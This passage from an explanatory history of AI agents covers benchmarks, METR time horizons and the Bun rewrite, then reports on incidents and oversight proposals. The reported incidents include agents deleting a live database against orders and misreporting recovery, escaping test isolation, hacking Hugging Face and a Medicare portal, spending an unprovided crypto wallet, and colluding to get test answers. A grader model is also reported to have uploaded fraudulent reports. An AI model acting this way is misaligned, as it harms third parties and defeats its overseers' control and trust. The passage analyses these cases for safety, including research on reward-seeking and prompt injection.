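Developers turn a model into an agent by adding a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and can be a few dozen lines long. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The scaffold collects an observation, such as an error message, and looks up anything relevant in its stored notes. It prompts the model for the next action, checks that the action is permitted and properly formed, carries it out, and stores the result before starting again. The scaffold is essentially the "master" program that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011.

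The loop was easy to write, but early versions such as AutoGPT, which drew a lot of attention in 2023, rarely finished anything difficult, in large part because small errors add up. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Raising its accuracy on each step to 99.9% increases that to 90%. An agent that notices its mistakes can recover, but as Xu explains, a model that has only imitated experts has had little practice at this, because its errors lead to situations the experts never faced. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks gives it that practice.

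Xu also recommends separating an agent's planner from its executor and giving the executor tighter permissions. A person can then approve the dangerous steps, such as making a payment, and let the agent look things up freely.

### What tools add to the same model

A new agent can act, but it also knows more than an old chatbot. The cleanest evidence of how much the ability to act contributes therefore comes from giving one model the same test with and without tools. These scores, which the models' developers published in 2025, are old, but the comparison is still informative.

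| Model | Test | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 99.5% | Running Python code |
| o3 (OpenAI) | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.3% | 24.9% | Python and web browsing |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Humanity's Last Exam | 23.9% | 44.9% | Mainly search and Python |

Giving o4-mini Python removed more than nine-tenths of its remaining errors on a school mathematics competition, probably by preventing slips in calculation. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, tools raised o3's score slightly and nearly doubled the score of Kimi, which came out seven months later and had more training in using tools. Some of that gain comes from looking up facts, so it reflects access to information as well as skill.

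A model could use all of these tools while fairly tightly confined. It could run Python on a walled-off computer, and a developer could replace the live internet with a stored copy. The scores are evidence that a model answers better when it can calculate and look things up. They provide little evidence about how useful it is to let the model send emails or change files, because the exams don't require it to do either.

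Tests of office work are better suited to that. GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen, and OpenAI estimates it would need about 40 minutes per task. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7%, at about 75 minutes per task. A model that couldn't click or type would score close to zero, no matter how much it knew about spreadsheets.

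### How long a task can be

The best-known measure of what agents get done comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It gives agents tasks, mostly in software, that people have also attempted, and rates each by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task it completes half the time. GPT-4's was about four minutes in 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that forecast was much too low.

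The 12 hours is the time a person would need, not how long the agent runs, and the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. It is also the task length at which Opus 4.6 would succeed only half the time. METR estimated that the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about an hour. If the model had the same chance of failing in every hour of a task, a 50% chance of success at 12 hours would imply an 80% chance at nearly four. The one-hour estimate suggests that some fairly short tasks contain a step the model can't do at all.

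The trend is better established than any single estimate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), horizons on the original plot doubled every four months, and METR's November update also found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier in the year, estimated growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of the computing budget and could no longer grow so quickly.

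Two reanalyses show which parts of METR's results to trust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models and found that, between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. A model's horizon can therefore go from three minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

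METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. More basically, the plot can't isolate what acting contributes, because all the recent models on it work as agents and the curve combines gains in knowledge, reasoning and persistence.

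### A million lines in eleven days

A rewrite of Bun comes closer to separating them. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and supplied an early version of Claude Fable 5 for the rewrite.

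Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating one language into the other. Then, for each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the new version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. Sumner had banned the agents from running the compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can execute, because it was too slow. At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner said that none of the code worked when they finished.

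The agents were then allowed to use the compiler. They read its error messages, changed the code and tried again, then did the same with Bun's own tests, which make more than a million checks. Eleven days after the start, the new version passed them all on six kinds of computer. The models already knew both languages on the first day, and reviewing one another's work had caught real bugs. Running the code gave them the information they lacked about where they were wrong.

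In principle, a person could have run the compiler for the agents and pasted in the results. But the agents saved 6,502 changes. At ten minutes each, relaying and approving them would have taken one person about 27 working weeks. Sumner instead read samples of the output, looked for recurring problems and changed the agents' instructions. Early on, several agents overwrote one another's work with version-control commands, so Sumner banned those commands.

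At its peak the project ran about 64 agents at once, and it cost around $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The new version introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, and corrected 128 old ones. Anthropic put it into its own coding product in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, inspected an installed copy of the product and found an unreleased version of Bun, which supports Sumner's account.

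This job was unusually well suited to agents because the old program defined exactly what the new one should do, and the tests could check the result without human judgment.

### Work that nobody can check automatically

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work, where people have to judge the results. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and require models to use tools and gather the background they need. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average.

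Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* describes a further test, from November 2026, of six models on work done by Epoch's own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

The top-scoring model also differs by subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives that model a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167.

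METR found that models are weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models research published up to 2025 and had them propose what to do next. Their proposals matched the broad directions researchers took in 2026 but were far behind on specific approaches. This test is harsh, because a good idea gets no credit if nobody pursued it that year.

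Reinforcement learning can't easily fix this, because it needs a reliable score, such as whether code compiles. Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare research proposals and built a benchmark of 92 pairs, focusing on cases where people tend to agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that a researcher will agree with the benchmark's choice only 77% of the time. Training against such labels would teach a model a lot of noise.

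### Letting one system plan and another carry out

Karnofsky had wanted a machine that works out what to do and leaves the doing to somebody else. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) built something like this in *TasteVal* to test how well models design experiments. The model being tested, called the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words but can't write or run the code for it. A "Coder", which is always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment and reports the results, and the Researcher decides what to try next.

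The eight tasks come from AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each run may use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked through the same Coder, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model gets a "compute multiplier" of 2.

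The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months. Their efficiency at reaching a good result is therefore improving faster than their ability to surpass it.

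Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs as a single agent to check whether dividing the work held models back. Its multiplier was 0.80, against 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The ratio of the two multipliers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.69 to 1.67, so either arrangement could have a moderate advantage. The single agent cost about half as much and ran roughly three times as many training runs, but it checked its scores less often and was slightly more likely to act on random variation.

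This is good evidence that a system can plan experiments well without carrying them out itself. It does not vindicate Karnofsky's tool, because the Coder was also an agent, and the pair ran for up to 120 hours without a person approving each experiment. If a technician had replaced the Coder, the Researcher might have planned just as well but waited much longer for results. Separating the two does let developers check the messages between them, and in TasteVal other models screened every one.

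The Researcher also depended on seeing results. In another part of the study, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. A naive guess has an error of 0.61, and unavoidable randomness accounts for an error of at least 0.21. The best models have closed about half the gap between the two. A system that only thinks can therefore skip some experiments, but it still needs somebody to run the rest.

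It also needs to know what counts as success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a wholly new idea, but neither did any of the human ones, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to produce one.

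### The argument from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025) that human text could not take AI much further. They said developers had already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model. More fundamentally, they argued, a system that learns by imitation can't get beyond what people already understand. A machine trained on the ideas of 1700 might have reasoned well about Newton's mechanics, but its data would not have shown where Newton was wrong.

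Silver and Sutton therefore wanted agents that learn continuously from the results of their own actions, over months or years. The rewards would come from measurable effects, such as a patient's resting heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of the agent's plan. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated around 100 million more by working with a proof checker. They accepted that such agents would give people fewer chances to step in, but thought an agent that kept learning might notice when it was upsetting people and change its behaviour.

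The claim about running out of data is plausible. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch estimated in 2024 that, if trends continued, developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data from the models' own interactions, both in simulations and in the real world. Silver and Sutton propose the same remedy, but it doesn't require every useful interaction to take place outside a computer.

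In late 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a different difficulty with reinforcement learning. A model may write thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. Turing had made the same complaint about teaching a child the poem "Casabianca" with blows. Predicting text gives a model a correction at every token, so it learns the basics much faster that way. R1-Zero could learn from rewards alone because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of text. If it had started as an untrained network, it would almost never have produced a correct answer to be rewarded for.

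The mathematical results of 2026 settle part of the dispute. Machines solved problems that no person had solved, so training that begins with imitation can lead beyond existing human knowledge. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that learning from results works better than imitation alone. But the models started from human text, and they needed no heart-rate data or power over anyone's affairs. They practiced largely with proof checkers and code, where a mistake wastes only computing time.

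Their argument is strongest in fields without such a checker, which are also the fields where agents still do worst. A model that could try thousands of research questions and see which ones led to useful results might well develop the judgement that METR found missing. But a research question can take years to produce them, and the model would have to wait whether it ran the project itself or read about it afterwards.

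## Harm done by agents, and proposals to limit autonomy (2023–2026)

Once a model has tools, its mistakes can change things outside the conversation. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out that people can usually check and correct a chatbot's false statement. If an agent with access to a bank account acts on the same error, the result can be hard to reverse, and the agent may repeat the mistake before anyone notices.

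### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with a coding agent made by Replit. He had told the agent repeatedly, in capital letters, to make no more changes without permission. It deleted the app's live database anyway, along with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The loss was of data, though some reports said the agent had deleted the company's code. The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the records, but he tried and succeeded.

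Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating live databases from development databases, and promised a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. This optional mode is close to Karnofsky's tool, and would have prevented the deletion. Making the agent work on a copy of the database would also have prevented it, and Lemkin would have kept much more of the agent's usefulness.

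### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. The agents got online anyway, exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many were looking for the answers to the test.

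The agents obtained some private data and a large number of credentials, and copied private test material into a public collection. OpenAI said its own customers' data and its products were unaffected. It called the incident a "warning shot" and responded with stricter isolation, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of the models' written reasoning. It also began to assess an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American that this kind of oversight should be standard.

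The role-playing experiments with oracles had tested whether a machine could persuade people to release it. OpenAI's agents found gaps in the system meant to isolate them, so they did not have to persuade anybody. The system's builders had left it partly connected so that models could install software.

OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of misbehaviour. The first six cases under a new disclosure framework appeared in September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By mid-October there were 19, most from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). OpenAI had typically taken months to discover or disclose them.

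In one of these cases, a model working on a research task downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had rejected its request. Doubts about whether this was ethical appear several times in its written reasoning. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. OpenAI rated the case critical and says it has since improved its grading and blocked models from the live internet during training and testing.

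In another case, a model needed to make a payment to finish a test. It found the details of a cryptocurrency wallet online and used it to pay, although its testers had not provided it. The model reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". This happened on 26 June, and OpenAI found out in September.

In the most recent case, from 6 October, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings from an evaluation.

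Models from companies other than OpenAI also misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 24 incidents from public documents, most of which its compilers think happened during real use. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts don't show which company's models behave worse, because a company that publishes more about its failures will have more entries.

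### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI model, running without the usual safeguards, was assigned to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government released. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data.

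OpenAI told the agency responsible that the model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. SBS News reported in *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed.

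The direct harm therefore seems to have been small, but the response was slow. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. It emailed the agency's inbox for public tips on 10 September, and staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had handled the aftermath.

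A model with no internet connection could not have done this, but it would be hard to let an agent look things up online and still reliably prevent it from doing the same again. According to OpenAI's email, the agent used the portal's public interface, without an account or password. Visiting a website means sending it a request, so an agent that can browse freely can also send harmful requests. A stored copy of the relevant pages would have been safer, but it would have included only what someone had thought to store.

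For most of these cases, there was a limit well short of banning agents that might have been enough.

| Case | What the agent could do | Narrower limit |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | Change live records | Let it work only on a copy |
| Hugging Face | Reach other computers during a test | Run the test on a fully disconnected computer |
| Medicare portal | Send requests to live websites | Supply stored copies of public pages |
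| Cryptocurrency payment | Spend money | Have a person approve payments |
| Fraudulent grading reports | Report its findings | None, if people rely on the reports |

The grader is the exception because its job was to report. If people trust its reports, a false one can mislead them even if a staff member uploads it.

### Harms that need no agent

Flattery is another harm a chatbot can do with words alone, and training on human approval can encourage it. Bengio warns in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a chatbot can strengthen a user's false beliefs or raw emotions, sometimes with tragic results.

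Bad advice can also do harm on a large scale. Suppose a chatbot has a billion conversations a day and gives dangerous advice in one out of every million. That is 1,000 conversations a day, and only the people who asked are checking the answers. A criminal can also use a model to write a convincing fraudulent letter and then mail it himself.

Other harms require both an agent and an attacker. Agents read web pages and emails, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Syed and colleagues cite a test of 30 agents in which one based on GPT-4 followed such instructions about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and the rate is weak evidence about current ones. A chatbot without tools could also follow hidden instructions, but it could only give its user a misleading answer, whereas an agent might forward the user's files.

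### Why the agents cheated

Some people blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor instructions, since OpenAI had told the agents to solve a problem and presumably hadn't told them not to break into another company for the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the agents were in some sense doing as they were told, but argues that misalignment was always going to work this way. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

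The agents' own reasoning is better evidence. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, then weighed that against the goal of finding a solution. The model in the cryptocurrency case questioned whether it had permission, and the one in the hospital case questioned whether its actions were ethical. Lemkin's instruction was also very clear. Better instructions would surely prevent some accidents, but these systems often had the relevant information and went ahead anyway.

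A second explanation is the tests themselves. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the two companies put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let agents get online, and on problems that were too hard or even impossible. OpenAI's figures support the claim about difficulty. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

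Persistence can't be the whole explanation, because most of the agents already had the right answer. They had read online that the test's scoring program also checked how a solver had found the answer, and some spent days attacking Hugging Face to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, so the extra effort could not have improved their scores.

The agents also influenced one another. One stopped because it recognised that it should not harm outside systems, and another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. A limit that works for one agent may therefore fail when hundreds can exchange messages.

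Bengio puts more weight on training, both the imitation of human text and the reinforcement learning that follows. When a scoring program fails to detect cheating, it rewards the cheating and makes it more likely to recur. Bengio also thinks that imitation and reinforcement learning together can produce a tendency towards self-preservation, which appears throughout human writing and helps with almost any goal.

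OpenAI's investigation supports the part about cheating. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the break-in. The published accounts provide much less evidence of self-preservation, because seeking test answers could explain most of what the agents did.

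### Testing for reward-seeking

A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same way as one that tries to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gave models false beliefs about the grader's preferences.

They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They used training rather than a prompt to convey this information because a capable model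 might have disbelieved a prompt or recognised a test.

Each copy then worked on a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

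The rate at which the late version broke the promise fell from about 87%, before it learned from any documents, to 9%. This version could keep a promise, but whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward.

Højmark and colleagues tested whether late versions were just better at absorbing documents of any kind, using harmless matters of coding style such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers as training went on. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers. So the models were becoming more sensitive to graders in particular.

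In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

This is good evidence that training on results can produce reward-seeking. It comes mainly from one training run, the trend varied between tests, and safety training might have changed the behaviour of the finished product. The method also doesn't show whether a model values reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the evidence fits Bengio's account of cheating better than an account based only on careless instructions.

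The operational explanations are still useful. The gaps in isolation explain how the agents got out, and the impossible tasks help explain when they tried. Training is the best available explanation of why they were willing to try. If training is the cause, taking away a model's tools would reduce the damage it could do without removing the tendency, and a reward-seeking adviser might still write whatever it expected its grader to like.

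### Calls to stop short of full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face proposed the strictest limit on autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025). OpenAI's agents broke into the company the following year. The lowest level of the paper's scale of autonomy is a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next. Models at a higher level choose which tool to use, and models above those decide whether to take another step. The highest level is a system that can write and run its own code without a person constraining it.

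"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" (2025) argued that the risks to people grow as they give up more control, and recommended semi-autonomous systems instead. It cited a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People found the error by checking other warning systems, but an automatic response could have started a nuclear war.

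The example strongly supports keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions. It is a weaker case against all agents at the top of the scale, because the scale measures what a system decides but not what it can affect. An agent that writes and runs any code it chooses on a disconnected computer may be much less dangerous than a simpler one with access to a company's bank account.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, proposed a different limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He was most concerned about systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures is highly capable but narrow. A driverless car is highly autonomous but does only one job. A chatbot can be general and intelligent and leave the acting to people. Aguirre thought people could get most of what they want from systems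 like these, with only one or two of the three properties.

A rule against combining autonomy, generality and intelligence is hard to enforce, because a developer can turn a general and intelligent model into an agent by adding a short scaffold. Aguirre therefore also proposed a ceiling on developers' computing power and strict legal liability for the makers of systems with all three properties. The ceiling would apply before anyone had built an agent, but it would also block some models that nobody intended to use as agents.

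Participants at an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, including staff of the leading AI companies, took a more moderate position. They listed limited autonomy as one of many methods for building safer systems. They also agreed on principles for agents, such as giving each one only the permissions it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. These principles would allow a very autonomous agent if its operators could show that they had contained the risk.

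### Making engineers justify an agent

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, want engineers to first ask whether a job needs an agent. They give six criteria and apply them to a system that prepares hospital patients to go home. The system would compare medication lists, deal with insurers, book appointments and draft instructions for the patient.

1. **Are the steps unpredictable?** Yes. The work is full of exceptions, so nobody can fix the order in advance.
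2. **Is the information messy?** Yes. It includes doctors' notes, insurers' letters and ambiguous medical histories.
3. **Does the job involve acting in several systems?** Yes, because hospitals and insurers keep separate records.
4. **Can people check progress?** Yes. They can see whether the medication lists agree and whether a clinician has signed off.
5. **Can the team limit the harm?** Yes. Nothing becomes final until a clinician approves it, and a log records every use of patient data.
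6. **Will it beat the existing method by an amount chosen in advance?** The team must show that delays and medication errors fall by at least 20% over 90 patients.

The system passes, but Arora and colleagues still limit what it may do. It may read charts by itself and draft instructions for a clinician to approve, but it may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to a patient or change a standing prescription. It must stop if important data are missing for two hours. A proposed agent for reviewing code fails four of the six criteria, because its steps are predictable, its material is well structured, it only needs to read the code, and it would bring little improvement. An ordinary model with a good prompt would be enough.

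The sixth criterion is useful because it requires a team to say what would count as failure, but 90 patients may be too few to show whether the system has failed. If one discharge in ten involves a medication error, the hospital would expect nine errors among 90 patients. A 20% improvement would reduce that to about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fifth criterion depends on clinicians reading what they approve, and they may stop doing so if the system is usually right.

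By the same criteria, OpenAI's research on medical spending might have justified using an agent, since the work was open-ended and involved messy information. But an agent with live internet access and reduced safeguards would have failed the criterion of limiting harm.

Other guidance adjusts the precautions to the system's powers. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) recommends stricter controls for agents that can do more, such as make payments or publish statements in an organisation's name. Syed and colleagues sort uses by the harm a failure could cause, from looking up information to running critical infrastructure. Companies do not appear to apply such advice consistently, or at least do not report doing so. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had no published internal safety evaluation.

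### The case for letting agents act

People who favour autonomy often start by arguing that some actions can't wait for approval. A driverless car that waited for permission to brake would be more dangerous than one that didn't. OpenAI similarly argues that security safeguards must now operate as fast as the agents do. Its agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and the alert that led to their discovery came 11 days later, on 19 July. An automated defence with the power to disconnect them might have cut that delay to minutes, though it too would be acting without approval.

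Another reason is that agents can produce more work than people can review. When Sumner's agents rewrote Bun, he could read only samples of their work, and approving every change would have taken months. OpenAI's search for past misbehaviour covered billions of training and evaluation runs, more than any human staff could have read.

Anthropic has argued that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), it found that new users of its coding agent let the agent work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic took this to mean that they had moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

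That is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo. It is less suitable for deleting records or spending money, because the harm may be done before anyone can intervene. It also depends on somebody watching, and in several of OpenAI's cases nobody noticed for months.

Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for agents, argued in *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025) that competition will keep developers from stopping at tools that assist workers, because AI that can replace a worker entirely will be more valuable and somebody will build it. Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion, since it sells to such developers. The commercial pressure is real, but governments have kept valuable products off the market before, including drugs that have not passed safety trials. Competition makes it costly for one company to limit autonomy by itself, which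 is a reason for rules that apply to its rivals as well.

These arguments are strongest for jobs where fast action matters and mistakes are easy to correct, but they do not show that an agent needs every permission its operator could give it. For example, a coding agent can work overnight on a copy of a database and wait until morning for permission to change the original.

### What the law requires

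No major jurisdiction bans autonomous agents in general. The closest thing to a limit is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions, including for explicit consent, but even then people can usually ask for a human to intervene.

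The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that a person can monitor, override and stop them. The Act does not require anyone to approve each action. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the oversight rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

For the most powerful general models, the Act concentrates on reporting. According to Fortune (2026), Article 55 requires their providers to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, usually within 15 days but within two in the most severe cases. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a report from OpenAI about a German wiki that OpenAI's agents had hijacked. In the Medicare case, at least 29 days passed between OpenAI's internal record of the breach and its email to the Australian agency. That would have missed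 a 15-day deadline if one had applied and regulators had counted the breach as serious.

Fortune also reported that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data but hurts nobody could easily fall under neither category.

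In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for agents, under which organisations should limit an agent's access in advance and decide which actions need a person's approval. Australia's government plans to introduce dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age reports that the Medicare breach has strengthened the case for it.

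## Scientist AI, a predictor built to have no goals (2025–2026)

Permissions and laws limit what an agent may do, but they don't change how its developers train it. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the problem starts with the training. He blames the agents' cheating in 2026 on imitation and reinforcement learning. By then he had been working for two years on a system that would avoid both.

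Bengio and his colleagues published the idea in February 2025 under the name Scientist AI. In their design, one part of the system would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by working out what those theories imply and how much to trust each one. They said the system could help researchers, check the actions that agents propose, and help people build smarter AI more safely. They also argued that a system can understand agents without being one, much as a criminologist can predict burglaries without committing them.

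In June 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build the system. A year later its researchers published a formal safety case, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. "Disinterested" means the predictor has no stake in what happens after it answers.

### From a claim to an answer

Suppose a company's website says its herbal pill prevents migraines. (The pill and all figures about it are invented.) A language model learns to predict sentences like this one, so if most web pages about the pill come from people selling it, the model will learn that praise usually follows the pill's name.

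Scientist AI would begin by rewriting the sentence as "The company's website stated in 2025 that the pill prevents migraines", which is true whether or not the pill works. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. Their example is a statement by the Flat Earth Society that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements may enter the data as facts. Everything else enters as a claim, with its source and date.

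Developers then train a neural network, the Predictor, to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a starting estimate, called a prior, and all the data. Suppose one herbal pill in ten works. A company would advertise a pill that works 90% of the time and one that doesn't 80% of the time. After reading the website, the right probability that this pill works is

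(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.11.

The advertisement barely changes the estimate, because the company would probably have published it whether or not the pill worked. A clinical trial changes it more. If a trial finds a benefit 80% of the time when a pill works and 5% of the time when it doesn't, a favourable result raises the probability that the pill works from 11% to 67%. Nobody can do this calculation exactly for everything people have written, so the network has to approximate it.

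Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes possible hidden causes of what the company and the trial's researchers wrote. One is the plain statement "The pill prevents migraines", which never appears in the data. Whenever somebody makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's being true among the possible explanations. It could also propose that the company wanted to sell pills, or that the patients in the trial had guessed who was getting the real one. The Predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities until they fit the data and one another.

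The Explainer can also help when a user asks a question. A patient wants to know how likely she is to have fewer migraines next month if she takes the pill. Suppose 70% of patients improve if the pill works, and 40% improve if it doesn't, because migraines come and go. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

0.67 × 0.7 + 0.33 × 0.4 ≈ 0.60.

The network can also answer directly, without using the explanations. If its direct answer is 75%, the two answers conflict, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

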